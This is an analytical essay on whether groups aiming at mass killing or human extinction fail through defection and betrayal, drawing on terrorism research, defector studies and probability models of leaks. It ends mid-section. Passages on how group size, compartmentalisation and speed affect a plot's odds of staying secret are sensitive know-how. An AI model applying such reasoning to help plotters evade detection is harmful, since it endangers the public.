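# Fragile commitment in groups that aim at mass killing, and what it means for the risk from individuals

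## The claim that groups aiming at mass death tend to fall apart

Groups that set out to kill very large numbers of people need help, and some writers on terrorism and human extinction think this need partly protects everyone else. Many of the people a founder wants to recruit will never join, and those who do may lose their nerve, leave or go to the police. This claim is about the people who might use destructive tools. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, complained that scholars of existential risk (threats of human extinction or of a permanent, severe decline) had hardly studied such people, though they had studied the tools at length.

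A plot on this scale needs people with the technical skill, people to do the routine work and people to pay for it, and everyone who knows about it must keep quiet, perhaps for years. In *The Atomic Terrorist*, the political scientist Mueller (2008) lists among the barriers to nuclear terrorism the need to recruit specialised scientists and the need to keep total secrecy through a long period of development. Recruitment makes secrecy harder, because each new specialist is another person who has to keep the secret.

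A *catastrophic project* is an organised effort whose aim, or accepted result, is mass killing or human extinction. The definition is broad because the aims vary. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, distinguishes four: killing a large part of the population, destroying civilisation, setting off an apocalyptic war or other global violence, and causing extinction. *Omnicidal* describes only the aim of killing all or nearly all human beings. *Ideological commitment* is readiness to make serious personal sacrifices to act on a doctrine, not merely to profess it. *Defection* means leaving a project, refusing its orders or working against it. A defection is a *betrayal* when a participant, or someone a participant has told, informs outsiders who could stop the project. *Cohesion* is a group's capacity to keep members acting together, whatever their reasons for staying.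 Those reasons include fear and wages, so a group may hold together even after its members have stopped believing.

The claim has three versions, about recruitment, cohesion and long-run failure. Evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

### Too few recruits

In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) begin their version of the claim by conceding that at least a handful of the world's roughly eight billion people will almost certainly decide to exterminate humanity, since some are severely depressed, traumatised, delusional or devoted to a private system of belief. Ackerman told Stone (2023), in *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI*, that there are definitely people who would like to destroy humanity, but that he does not lose sleep over it at the moment.

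One person working alone has a much harder task than several people working together along every route to extinction that Kallenborn and Ackerman examine. If a group has to act, its members in most cases all need a similar motive. People join violent movements out of family obligation, for love or for the thrill of it, but Kallenborn and Ackerman assume that few if any of these motives would bring someone to accept the destruction of the world. That leaves ideology, a system of belief made to be shared. This is reassuring because far fewer ideologies could lead a group to seek human extinction than there are private reasons that could lead one person to wish for it.

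The argument is plausible, but its assumption that participants must share a motive is weak. A technician who doesn't know the purpose of the work need not want anyone dead, and a supplier may want only money. A group's doctrine can also change after people join. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, began as a religious organisation and turned to violence later, so a person could join for reasons unrelated to mass death.

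Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term. They base this estimate partly on the shortage of recruits, but they also put great weight on capability, which they say has fallen vastly short of ambition in every case so far.

### Members who doubt, leave or inform

The cohesion version of the claim concerns groups that already exist and break down from within. A member may lose faith, quarrel with the leader or balk when ordered to act. A Cato Institute chapter on nuclear alarmism extends the point to bribed insiders. Terrorists who tried to corrupt insiders would have to pay off a series of greedy confederates, any of whom could betray the plot. Even a confederate with no moral qualms might inform for a reward or to escape prison, and each additional confederate adds to the danger.

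The cohesion claim is easiest to support for hired confederates, though, because they never believed in the cause. Their unreliability is weak evidence about a sect whose members have given up their homes and savings for it. The claim is interesting only if it also holds for believers.

This claim does have one advantage over the recruitment claim in that it can be tested against history. When recruitment fails, nothing happens and nobody writes it down, whereas a group that forms and then falls apart leaves behind former members, informers and court testimony. The record is still skewed, because a plot that three friends quietly dropped after a month will never reach an archive.

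### Movements that fail in the end

The remaining version of the claim is about whole movements and regimes over decades. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al., 2026) defines ideological fanaticism by three traits that reinforce each other: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. The paper then considers how such movements are likely to fare and lists several handicaps.

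Fanatics make poor allies, because they tend to regard rival fanatics as mortal enemies and moderates as corrupt. They reject evidence, which slows their science and leads to bad strategy. The Islamic State, for instance, wasted resources holding Dabiq, a Syrian town of no strategic importance, because prophecy named it as the site of the final battle. Fanatics also lose talented people, as when Jewish scientists fled Nazi Germany for the democracies, where their work helped to defeat it.

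Althaus and colleagues qualify nearly all of this. They note that Hitler and Stalin cooperated for almost two years. Fanatical regimes have also shielded weapons research from their own dogma or stolen what they could not develop, and the harshest closed their borders to keep people in. They also credit fanatics with strengths, including fervent mass followings and a willingness to take measures others would refuse.

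Even without those qualifications, long-run failure would offer little protection, because it is slow and a doomed movement may kill millions of people first. The Holocaust began less than 25 years after the Nazi party was founded. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and it took foreign armies to bring down the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia in the late 1970s.

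### Why extinction is a special aim

Most violent causes can offer members something in return for the risk, such as land, power, revenge or a better life for their children. Even a suicide attacker usually dies for the sake of others. Extinction would kill the member, the member's family and the people the cause is meant to serve. Kallenborn and Ackerman observe that it would also leave no human being to receive the terrorist's message, which would have to be meant for God, nature or some later species.

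Torres uses a thought experiment in the 2016 paper to show how unusual the aim is. Suppose everyone on Earth had access to a doomsday button. Anyone who pressed it to cause extinction would have to place no value on their own survival and want everyone else dead. That rules out states and political terrorists, who want to change the world and go on living in it, and kamikaze pilots, who died so that their own side would survive. Torres knew of no notable group that had combined the two wishes. Heaven's Gate, an American sect that expected a spacecraft to collect its members' souls, ended in 1997 when 39 of them killed themselves, but they did not try to kill the rest of humanity.

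If people will make sacrifices only for a beneficiary, the most dangerous groups should also have the most trouble recruiting and keeping members. The exceptions are groups whose doctrine supplies a beneficiary, and each of the three ideologies that Kallenborn and Ackerman consider most likely to lead a group to seek human extinction can be read as supplying one.

They call the first *cathartic utopianism*, the belief that the present world is corrupt and that its destruction will usher in a better one. Many adherents expect a chosen few to survive the cataclysm and rebuild. Others accept that all physical life will end but trust that something immortal will remain or pass to a higher plane. Only activist believers are dangerous, because passive ones wait for God or fate to destroy the world. Adherents of the second, *extreme environmentalism*, want to benefit other species and the living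 planet. The manifesto of the Gaia Liberation Front describes humankind as a virus or a cancer, and the Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said he would sacrifice himself without hesitation if pressing a button meant that millions would die. Some radicals in this camp want less than human extinction. Ted Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, wanted only to end industrial civilisation.

The last of the three is *strong negative utilitarianism*, the view that morality consists in reducing suffering as far as possible. Taken literally, it could make killing everyone an act of kindness, a problem the philosopher R. N. Smart illustrated in 1958 with a benevolent world-exploder. Kallenborn and Ackerman found no violent group that had adopted the view as its platform. Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions* does list negative utilitarians, efilists (who think it better for sentient life to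 end) and the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement as wanting humanity to die out without successors. But the Movement rejects violence and coercion, as Torres notes, and wishing for extinction is very different from being ready to kill for it.

Belief in chosen survivors seems to be the most serious exception, because it gives members a personal reason to go on. The American group R.I.S.E. planned to repopulate the Earth with a small cadre of its own people, and Aum Shinrikyo taught that those under its protection could live through Armageddon. Followers of these groups didn't have to want their own deaths. A group that exempts its own members from extinction therefore avoids much of the special difficulty of recruiting for it.

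### Rival views and the death count

Several objections are more fundamental than these exceptions. One is that leaders may be able to make commitment last. Althaus and colleagues describe movements whose members compete to prove their loyalty and punish the slightest dissent. A leader can go further with a *purge*, removing, imprisoning or killing the movement's own members as suspected traitors. Another objection is that mass killing may need little commitment, since many followers of murderous movements have been conformists or opportunists.

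A group that is breaking up may be more dangerous than a stable one. According to Torres, the Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God in Uganda killed 778 people after a prophecy failed and its members grew restless.

The most forward-looking objection is that individuals may stop needing a group. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Bostrom (2019) uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for those who would act to destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves, and he considers what would follow if some technology put mass destruction within reach of individuals or small groups. A *lone attacker*, who plans and carries out an attack without belonging to a group that directs it, has no comrades who might defect. That leaves *leakage*, in which the attacker discloses the plan or intention to someone else beforehand. AI that could stand in for accomplices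 would make this objection more pressing.

Althaus and colleagues judge that ideological fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, counting only intentional mass killing, not accidental famines or pandemics. In a separate tally by perpetrator, they attribute 174 million deaths to fanatical actors, about 69 percent of all deaths from mass violence in the period, and 40 million, or 16 percent, to actors who were not fanatical. They also report that the ten worst events, whatever their cause, account for 181 million of 266 million deaths, or 68 percent, which is a different measure from the 69 percent attributed to fanatical actors.

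The essay notes that it was not written by historians, that the death tolls are uncertain, and that its choices about how to group and classify events are debatable. It also names other causes, including political instability, competition for power and historical grievances. Calling fanaticism a major driver of an atrocity does not mean that most of the killers were fanatics. Still, the numbers would have to be enormously wrong for it to be true that fanatical projects generally collapse before they do much harm.

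The count is less informative about small conspiracies. By the essay's figures, totalitarian regimes were responsible for 60 percent of the deaths and authoritarian regimes for another 30 percent. Those regimes could use armies, police and payrolls to keep people working who believed in very little, but a cell of eight people has none of these. The data also cover only events with more than 100,000 deaths. They leave out every group that broke up early, so they can't be used to estimate how often fragile commitment stopped a project before it reached that size.

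Individual cases can fill part of that gap, as long as whether commitment failed is kept separate from whether its failure reduced the number of deaths. Commitment fails when members doubt, refuse, leave or inform. This does not necessarily reduce deaths, because a defector may leave without warning anyone, speak too late, or give a frightened leader a reason to strike sooner.

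## Why members leave and why they stay

People who leave violent groups often still believe in the cause. They leave because they fall out with a commander, lose patience with the tactics or become exhausted. Other members have the same complaints but stay for years, some out of devotion and some because they would lose too much by leaving.

### Disappointment more often than disbelief

*Why they leave* (Altier, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) draws on 87 autobiographies, dating from 1912 to 2011, by current and former members of terrorist organisations. The writers had made bombs, kept lookout, written propaganda or shot people for left-wing, right-wing, nationalist and religious groups. The researchers counted 185 periods of sustained involvement and 170 departures, then compared the voluntary departures with the involuntary ones.

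The analysis separates *push factors*, experiences inside the group that drive a member away, from *pull factors*, attractions outside it such as a marriage, a job or an amnesty. Writers more often said that push factors played a large part in their decision. They cited disillusionment with the group's strategy or actions, disagreements with leaders or comrades, dissatisfaction with daily tasks and burnout more often than a change of belief. According to Peace Science Digest's *Reasons for Leaving Terrorist Organizations*, a summary of the study, loss of faith in the ideology played a role in 29 percent of decisions to leave. Fear of becoming a victim of violence was among the least common reasons.

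Still, 29 percent is a large share. Dalgaard-Nielsen, who has reviewed case studies of people leaving militant groups, describes once-dedicated extremists for whom central claims, such as the division of the world into "us" and "them", stopped making sense. For some this took years, and for others a single shocking experience was enough. Disbelief is also hard to distinguish from disappointment. A bomber who decides that killing shoppers is wrong has lost faith in a tactic and arguably in part of the creed, but a researcher has to classify him under one or the other.

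Disillusionment usually builds slowly. According to Peace Science Digest, Kenney and Chernov Hwang's 2021 study of British and Indonesian Islamist extremists found that people typically withdrew because disagreements grew over time, not because of one triggering event. Disillusionment may therefore come too late to stop a plot that needs four months.

### When a group breaks its own creed

The Islamic State did many things that its own believers could object to. For *Victims, Perpetrators, Assets*, a 2015 paper from ICSR, a radicalisation research centre at King's College London, Peter Neumann and his team collected every published story they could find of someone who had left the group and spoken about it. They found 58 that had appeared in the media between January 2014 and August 2015.

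Defectors from Islamic State had four main kinds of complaint. Many were dismayed that the group spent so much effort fighting other Sunni rebels and so little fighting the Syrian government. Others objected to its brutality towards Sunni Muslims, including civilians, hostages and its own fighters. Some had served under corrupt commanders whose conduct they thought un-Islamic. Others were disappointed by the living conditions. The Conversation's *Defecting jihadists help reveal why they signed up to Islamic State* mentions recruits who had expected luxury goods and cars but found hardship.

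NPR (2015) introduced an interview with Neumann by noting that many defectors from the Islamic State had not given up on jihad and disliked only the way the group waged it. A good number seem to have left because they took the creed seriously and thought the group did not.

*True Believers, Deserters, and Traitors* (Oppenheim, Steele and colleagues, 2015) tested that idea on a larger sample, using a 2008 survey of former combatants in Colombia. The paper examined 582 people who had first joined left-wing guerrilla groups such as the FARC. Of these, 506 had left individually through a government demobilisation programme, 27 had switched to the right-wing paramilitaries fighting the guerrillas, and the army had captured 49. Nobody could survey guerrillas who were still fighting, so the 49 captives stand in for those who stayed. This works only if capture is mostly a matter of chance. The researchers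 found no sign that captives had less military training than the others or came from one area.

About 14 percent of the sample said they had joined mainly because they believed in the group's ideology, and 17 percent because they needed money or work. Those who joined for ideology were nearly 85 percent less likely than the rest to switch sides, while those who joined for money or work were 3.8 times as likely as others to do so. But neither motive had a statistically significant effect on whether members left through the government programme.

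The finding about the government programme matters more for the question of betrayal. Guerrillas who demobilised received benefits, typically in exchange for information, so many of them informed on their group as well as leaving it. Belief made fighters much less willing to take up arms for the enemy, but there is no clear sign that it made them less willing to leave and talk. The comparison group had only 49 captives, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

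The guerrillas' doctrine committed them to defending the peasantry, and the survey asked whether a respondent's unit had taken goods from peasants by force. Every respondent who had joined for ideological reasons and answered yes had demobilised or switched sides. Oppenheim and colleagues call this strong evidence that believers abandon a group that violates its principles, and suggest that some switched sides to punish comrades who had made their sacrifices worthless.

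However, only 6.5 percent of the sample reported such abuse. If ideological joiners reported it at the same rate as everyone else, this finding depends on about five people. Roughly 92 percent of the sample had demobilised or switched, so there is a nearly two-in-three chance that five people picked at random would all be leavers. The idea is plausible, and the Islamic State stories are consistent with it, but the Colombian survey adds little support.

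Even if the idea is right, it offers limited comfort. Robbing peasants contradicted what the FARC taught its recruits, but a sect that teaches that the unworthy must die is following its doctrine when it kills them, so its strongest believers have no hypocrisy to object to. They are most likely to rebel when the sect harms people its doctrine had promised to protect.

The Colombian research also found that members who joined for economic reasons, with little belief in the cause, were less likely to leave if they had attended political classes. Such members tended to stay if their units robbed peasants, presumably because they shared in the proceeds. The FARC paid no wages and gave its fighters daily lessons in ideology. If such lessons work, a group that can't find enough committed recruits may be able to instill commitment after people join, which weakens the argument that too few people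 share the necessary motive at the start.

### Devotion to a group and devotion to a value

Some members seem almost unaffected by ordinary disappointment. *Identity fusion* is psychologists' term for a feeling of oneness with a group so strong that its fate feels like one's own. A *sacred value* is one that a person refuses to trade for any amount of money or comfort. Gomez, Vazquez and Atran (2023) combine the two ideas in the "devoted actor", someone who shares non-negotiable values with a group and will make serious sacrifices for them. They study sacrifices ranging from giving up material benefits to abandoning family and launching suicide attacks.

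*The devoted actor's will to fight* (Gómez and López-Rodríguez, 2017) reports the main field test, in which researchers interviewed frontline fighters against the Islamic State and some Islamic State fighters in northern Iraq. Because the fighters were hard to reach and the samples were small, the researchers also ran large online studies of Spanish noncombatants. Spain was a sensible choice because jihadists have repeatedly attacked it and vow to recover it as lost Muslim land.

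*Human Behaviour* (2017), a summary from the Oxford research centre CRIC, links willingness to fight and die to three things: commitment to sacred values, readiness to renounce one's kin for those values, and belief that one's own side was spiritually stronger than the enemy. Young adds in *Psychologists went to war-torn Northern Iraq* (2017) that commitment to a sacred value mattered most and that the value need not be religious.

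Readiness to renounce kin matters because family is one of the usual reasons members leave. A parent's plea or the wish to marry will have little effect on someone who already puts the cause above family. Consistent with this, Altier and colleagues also found that less committed members were more likely to report that something outside the group had drawn them away. But it's unclear from that evidence whether the weaker commitment came first, since a new partner may also weaken a person's commitment.

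The Iraqi study measured what people said they would sacrifice, but it did not record who deserted. Such statements are more believable from fighters at the front than from Spaniards answering a survey. The study also found devotion on both sides of the war, so devotion is not unique to murderous doctrines. Devotion does not guarantee obedience either, because a person who puts a value above family may also put it above the leader. The leader then has to keep persuading that person that the plan serves the value.

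### How a group makes leaving expensive

A member without that kind of devotion can still be reliable if they would lose too much by betraying the group. In *Religion, terrorism and public goods*, Berman and Laitin (2008) asked why some radical religious groups succeed so often at suicide attacks. They argue that the main difficulty is preventing betrayal, rather than finding people willing to die, because anyone who prepares the bomb, chooses the target or gets the attacker there could sell the plan to the authorities. They explain these groups' success by treating each group as a *club*, an organisation that provides its members with services and keeps others out.

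The model describes a place where the state provides little. Families need safety, schooling, and help when someone falls ill or loses work, and a religious community can supply these through mutual aid. But mutual aid attracts people who want the benefits while contributing as little as they can.

The group deters half-hearted applicants by making demands that only committed ones will accept, which may include years of study, strange dress, or a ban on ordinary pleasures and outside jobs. These demands are *signals* in the economist's sense, meaning that they reveal commitment because they are too burdensome to fake. Prohibitions also make life outside the group less rewarding, so members put more of their time into the community.

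Members come to depend on the group. A man would lose a great deal by leaving if his children attend the group's school and it paid his brother's hospital bill. Crimes that members commit together can also make it harder to leave, as they did in Aum Shinrikyo.

Let *V* be the value to an operative of remaining a member in good standing, and *B* the value of what he would gain by betraying an operation. If he considers only his own interest, he stays loyal as long as *V* is greater than *B*. The authorities will pay more to save an important target, so *B* grows with the size of the attack. This limits how large an attack each group can plan before a member has reason to betray it. A loose gang with a low *V* can rob a shop or ambush a patrol, but if it plans anything much bigger, someone will find it profitable to inform. A group that has screened its members and supports their families has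 a higher *V*, so it can attempt attacks that a traitor could sell for a great deal.

The model fits several patterns that Berman and Laitin report. For example, groups that also provide education and welfare are more effective at killing, and suicide attacks are more likely against well-defended targets, where an attacker would have little chance of escape. This evidence is indirect, because nobody observed operatives deciding whether to take a bribe. Groups that provide these services may also be larger, richer and better rooted in their neighbourhoods, any of which could make them deadlier.

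The same reasoning suggests that a group planning a catastrophe would be less stable. Membership is valuable mostly for its future benefits, such as a school place next year or help next winter, and a plot to kill everyone would end them. The plot would also give members a stronger reason to inform than any reward the police could offer, because informing would save their own lives and their families. By this logic, an openly omnicidal group should have great trouble keeping its plans secret. Groups that believe in chosen survivors are again the exception, because that belief makes membership the most valuable thing a person could have.

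### Doubts that nobody voices

The leader of such a group can't easily find out how loyal its members are, and neither can the police. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term *preference falsification* for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. In a group that punishes doubt, doubters have good reason to feign support, which persuades other doubters that they are alone. Islamic State defectors described something close to this. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Islamic State report*, fear of reprisal by the group and punishment by their home governments kept disillusioned people from speaking out and potentially widening the group's internal divisions.

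Kuran applied the idea to regimes that looked solid until shortly before they fell, such as the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989. The sociologist Mark Granovetter had shown in 1978 that a small difference can decide between stability and collapse. His example was a riot, but the same reasoning applies equally well to people leaving a group.

Suppose each member of a 100-person group has a *threshold*, the number of others who must leave before that member will leave too. One member has a threshold of 0, another of 1, another of 2, and so on up to 99. The member with threshold 0 leaves first. That departure is enough for the member with threshold 1 to leave, and then two departures are enough for the member with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 members have left.

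Now suppose the member who would have left after one departure needs to see two. The member with threshold 0 still leaves, but nobody has a threshold of 1 anymore, so no one follows and the other ninety-nine members stay.

The two groups are almost identical, with average thresholds of 49.5 and 49.51, and a confidential survey of loyalty would show no meaningful difference between them. Yet the first group disintegrates and the second loses only one member. The second group could still collapse if the police arrested any one of the remaining 99 and the others counted the arrest as a departure. The two waiting members would then leave, bringing the total to four, and the rest would follow as before.

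Real people don't have a fixed number of departures that would prompt them to leave too, and they seldom know exactly how many comrades have gone. A leader can exploit this by hiding departures or passing them off as secret missions, and by killing deserters so that it takes more departures before others follow. These methods cost money and need capable enforcers, which may be why a group in trouble can collapse so fast. *Why Rebels Stop Fighting*, a later study of Colombia that draws on military interviews with deserters, found that organisational decline drove desertion by weakening rewards, ideology and the threat of punishment.

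The example is discouraging for anyone who hopes a murderous group will fall apart, because a group can hold together even when many of its members have doubts, though one that looks united can also collapse. But the example applies only to leaving. Informing on the group doesn't require a cascade, because one person can do it with a phone call.

### The flood that did not come

When an apocalyptic group names a date for the end of the world, it puts its members' faith to a public test. The most famous account of such a test is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, had told her followers that a flood would strike North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue believers beforehand. The psychologists and several paid observers posed as believers to join the group.

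When no saucers came, according to the psychologists, Martin received a new message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Followers who had avoided publicity then began telephoning newspapers. Festinger used the case as a prominent early example of *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when a belief conflicts with what they know. He argued that committed believers who have one another's support may relieve this discomfort by trying to convert others. If he was right, a dangerous sect could become stronger after events refute its doctrine.

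Kelly (2025) disputes almost every important part of this story in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, after going through Festinger's newly unsealed papers. The group had recruited eagerly before the date. Charles Laughead, a physician and one of Martin's chief followers, had sent announcements to editors, and two appeared in a magazine. Martin was planning a book. The researchers' own notes describe members working hard to convince five visiting teenagers that they were among the elect.

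The researchers also helped to produce the behaviour they reported. Members had come to revere Riecken as "Brother Henry", and he did nothing to discourage it. When the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him and admitted that he had struggled with his faith in recent months, but when Riecken begged for help with his own doubts, Laughead responded with a passionate speech. "I've cut every bridge," he said. "I've turned my back on the world." Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened up only after this announcement, and then wrote the message about the cancelled flood.

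Laughead had recently lost his job at a university health centre for promoting Martin's teachings, so his speech is a good example of how a man's sacrifices can make it harder for him to doubt. The scene also shows how much one person's visible confidence can strengthen everyone else's, even when it is fake, as it was here.

The group soon dissolved. In 1955 a UFO magazine quoted Martin as saying that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and Kelly found no defence of the prophecy in the 24 volumes of her later teachings. His conclusion that belief died is a little strong, because he concedes that members acted on the new message for some days, and he found no formal recantation by Laughead or his wife Lillian. All three leaders gave up the prophecy but kept most of the worldview around it. They went on believing in messages from space and later pursued them together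 in Latin America.

Other research supports Kelly's main point. In 1962, Hardyck and Braden studied a Pentecostal group whose prophesied apocalypse did not arrive, and they did not find the burst of recruiting that Festinger's theory predicted. A Baha'i group studied in the 1980s shrank and lost conviction after a similar disappointment, and two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions hurt recruitment. Some influential reviews concluded that religious groups usually survive such failures. Kelly thinks this conclusion is mistaken because surviving sects are much easier to find and study than those that have disappeared.

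The Jehovah's Witnesses survived, so a failed date does not always destroy a group. Martin's group also faced ridicule in the press, police attention and an inquiry into Laughead's sanity, so it doesn't show the effect of disappointment alone. Her followers had only to wait for rescue, and when it didn't come they could go home. A group that has armed itself for the end can turn to violence instead, as the killings in Uganda after a failed prophecy showed.

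### The people who talk

Nearly everything known about why people leave comes from those who left, survived and agreed to speak. The 58 Islamic State defectors are a tiny fraction of the possibly tens of thousands of people who went to Syria. As The Conversation points out, ICSR acknowledged that such witnesses are unlikely to be representative and may not be entirely truthful. A man facing prosecution at home has good reason to say that the group deceived him. The autobiographers had their own incentives, and most former terrorists never write a book.

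In *Returning to the Fight*, Altier, Boyle and Horgan found high rates of return to violence in their sample of terrorists, except where a whole group had chosen to disarm. People who kept their radical beliefs or ties to associates involved in terrorism were more likely to go back. In *On Recidivism*, Sageman (2021) disputed the headline figure of 64.6 percent, arguing that the sample was unrepresentative and that the share of returners in a sample is not the rate at which terrorists in general return. His objection applies equally to the 29 percent who cited lost faith.

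The bigger gap is the lack of evidence about members who stayed. If most of them also disliked their leaders and their daily work, that dislike does little to explain who leaves. The autobiographical study partly addresses this by using people who left involuntarily as a comparison group, and the Colombian survey does so by using captives, but neither could question people who were still in a group and did not want to tell their story. Research on belief and its loss can also easily miss people who killed without much conviction, as many did in Nazi Germany.

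None of these groups was trying to end the human race, so we can only guess how well their members' reasons for leaving or staying would apply to a group that was. The studies of leaving also do not measure how often people who leave warn the intended victims. Statistics on foiled plots are better suited to that.

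## How the number of participants changes the odds of betrayal

A short formula gives a sense of how quickly the danger of betrayal grows as a plot takes on more people. Suppose that *n* people take part, that each has the same chance *h* of betraying the project in any given year, and that nobody's decision affects anyone else's. One person then stays silent for a year with probability 1 − *h*. Everyone has to stay silent for all *T* years that the project needs, so the probability that it survives is:

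(1 − *h*)^(*nT*)

Suppose *h* is 5 percent and *T* is three years. One person working alone then has about an 86 percent chance of avoiding betrayal, which in this case can only mean confessing or telling someone who informs. The chance is 74 percent for two people, 16 percent for twelve, and 0.05 percent, or about one in 2,200, for fifty.

The 5 percent is illustrative. Nobody has measured *h* for groups planning mass killing, and the results depend heavily on it. They also depend on speed, because the risk grows with the number of person-years. Twelve people who finish in four months run the same risk as one person who works for four years, and in either case the plan stays secret 81 percent of the time.

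A betrayal ends the project only if it reaches someone who believes it and acts. If the probability of that is *q*, the yearly chance that a given participant's betrayal ends the project drops from *h* to *hq*, and the project survives with probability (1 − *hq*)^(*nT*). If the authorities act on only 30 percent of betrayals, a group of twelve has a 58 percent chance of lasting three years.

| Participants | *h* = 5%, every betrayal stops the project | *h* = 5%, 30% of betrayals stop it | *h* = 1%, every betrayal stops it |
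|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 96% | 97% |
| 2 | 74% | 91% | 94% |
| 12 | 16% | 58% | 70% |
| 50 | 0.05% | 10% | 22% |

### Where the formula goes wrong

Members of a real group influence one another. One person's doubts can make others more likely to talk, which raises *h*. But shared attitudes also concentrate betrayals in certain groups, which helps plotters. Suppose that half of all twelve-person groups contain only people who would never talk, and the other half contain people who each have a 10 percent chance of talking per year. The average is still 5 percent, but 51 percent of the groups keep their secret for three years instead of 16 percent. This is because many of the betrayals happen in groups that a single betrayal would have stopped anyway. Nearly all the groups still operating after three years are the loyal ones.

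Leaders try to build a loyal group. They can screen recruits, watch them, and make their families dependent on the group, as in Berman and Laitin's club model. All of this lowers *h*. But the formula counts only participants, so it leaves out the risk that a candidate who hears the proposal will refuse and call the police.

Leaders can also divide up the secret. If fifty people work on a project and only five know enough to expose it, then *n* is closer to five, and the chance of lasting three years rises from 0.05 percent to 46 percent. This overstates the benefit somewhat, because a technician who doesn't know what the work is for may still mention something odd to a friend.

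The formula makes least sense for a government, because it assumes that an outside authority is stronger than the plotters and wants to stop them. An official who learns that his own government is planning a massacre may have nobody to tell except a foreign power, so *q* may be close to zero. If *q* is zero, the project survives no matter how many people know about it.

### A leak rate taken from exposed conspiracies

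Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate how often real conspirators give themselves away, to find out whether something as large as a faked moon landing could stay secret. In his model, each of *N* conspirators has a yearly probability *p* of leaking, by accident or on purpose, and one leak exposes the conspiracy. The chance of at least one leak in a year is φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, and the chance of exposure within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*t*φ).

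This gives almost the same result as the formula above when leak rates are small, but the two diverge when leak rates are large, because Grimes uses a probability, which can't exceed one, as if it were a rate. His model therefore allows no more than one leak a year on average, however many people know the secret. With fifty people, a 5 percent leak rate and three years, it gives a 6 percent chance of secrecy, while the simpler formula gives 0.05 percent.

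Grimes estimated *p* from three scandals that insiders exposed: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from black men with syphilis, and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. He took PRISM to involve 30,000 people for six years, Tuskegee 6,700 people for 25 years, and the FBI case 500 people for six years. He assumed that the chance of failure had reached at least one half by the time of exposure, then worked backwards to *p*. PRISM gave the lowest leak rate, about 4 in a million per person per year, and the FBI case gave the highest, about 245 in a million.

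At the lower rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with less than a 5 percent chance of exposure. A cell of twelve would have about a 0.015 percent chance of leaking over three years at that rate, and about a 1 percent chance at the FBI rate. If these estimates were right, the number of participants would hardly matter until a plot involved thousands of people.

There are good reasons not to apply these rates to terrorists. The 30,000 people in the PRISM estimate were the agency's entire staff. If only 300 of them knew about the programme, the true rate was a hundred times higher. Grimes deliberately chose high headcounts to give conspirators the best possible odds. However, the sample contains only conspiracies that came to light, which biases the rates upwards. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, a philosophical critique, calls the study seriously flawed and points out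 that nobody knows how many conspiracies succeed. The people in these three cases were also employees with careers to protect. Someone who learns that colleagues plan to kill thousands has a much stronger reason to talk, but may also have more to fear from doing so.

The original paper also contained an error that matters for groups that kill their own members. Three days after publication, nmrqip pointed out in a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016), that the formula failed when the number of conspirators changed over time. Grimes had multiplied the current year's risk by the number of years that had passed. In one of his examples, a conspiracy of 5,000 people lost half its members every ten years. Its chance of having been exposed peaked at 12 percent after 14 years and then fell, which is impossible because exposure can't be undone.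 Grimes's *Correction* (2016) adds up the risk year by year, which gives a chance of about 20 percent after 14 years, rising towards 30 percent. The results for conspiracies of constant size did not change.

A purge can therefore remove only the risk of future leaks, and it may make those who remain more likely to leak. Grimes thought that getting rid of conspirators quickly would probably cause panic and disunity among the rest.

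### Do plots with more people fail more often?

*Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) covers 86 plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009 that aimed to cause casualties or wreck critical infrastructure. Attackers carried out 18, counting those whose bombs failed, and the authorities stopped the other 68. People acting alone carried out nearly 30 percent of their plots, compared with 16 percent for groups. Small groups had the lowest share, at 11 percent. The share was 20 percent for plots linked to large organisations such as al-Qaeda, although small and fairly independent cells carried out most of those too.

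Groups succeed less often than individuals, as the formula predicts, but the drop is much smaller than it should be. If one person succeeds 30 percent of the time, three people who are each just as likely to give the plot away should succeed less than 3 percent of the time. Groups may offset the extra risk by selecting members more carefully, or the lone plotters may have failed for reasons that had little to do with anyone talking. With only 18 completed attacks, the gap between 30 and 16 percent could also easily be due to chance.

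A later count found a far bigger gap. *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), from START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, covers 121 plots between 1993 and 2017. Two-thirds involved only one person, but just 14 percent were the work of true "lone wolves", who had no outside guidance and did not deal face to face with people they believed were fellow jihadists. Of the plots by definite or possible lone wolves, 63 percent at least partly succeeded. That percentage fits 12 plots out of 19, which would leave about 13 successes among the other 102.

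This suggests that the number of people who know about a plot matters more than the number who take part in it. But some of the gap comes from the definition of a lone wolf. A man who confides in an undercover officer posing as a jihadist doesn't count as one, because he thought he was dealing with a comrade, and he is also very likely to end up in prison. The kind of attack matters too. Successful attacks in the data were more often armed assaults, while foiled ones were more often bombings, which take longer to prepare.

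### Who gives plots away

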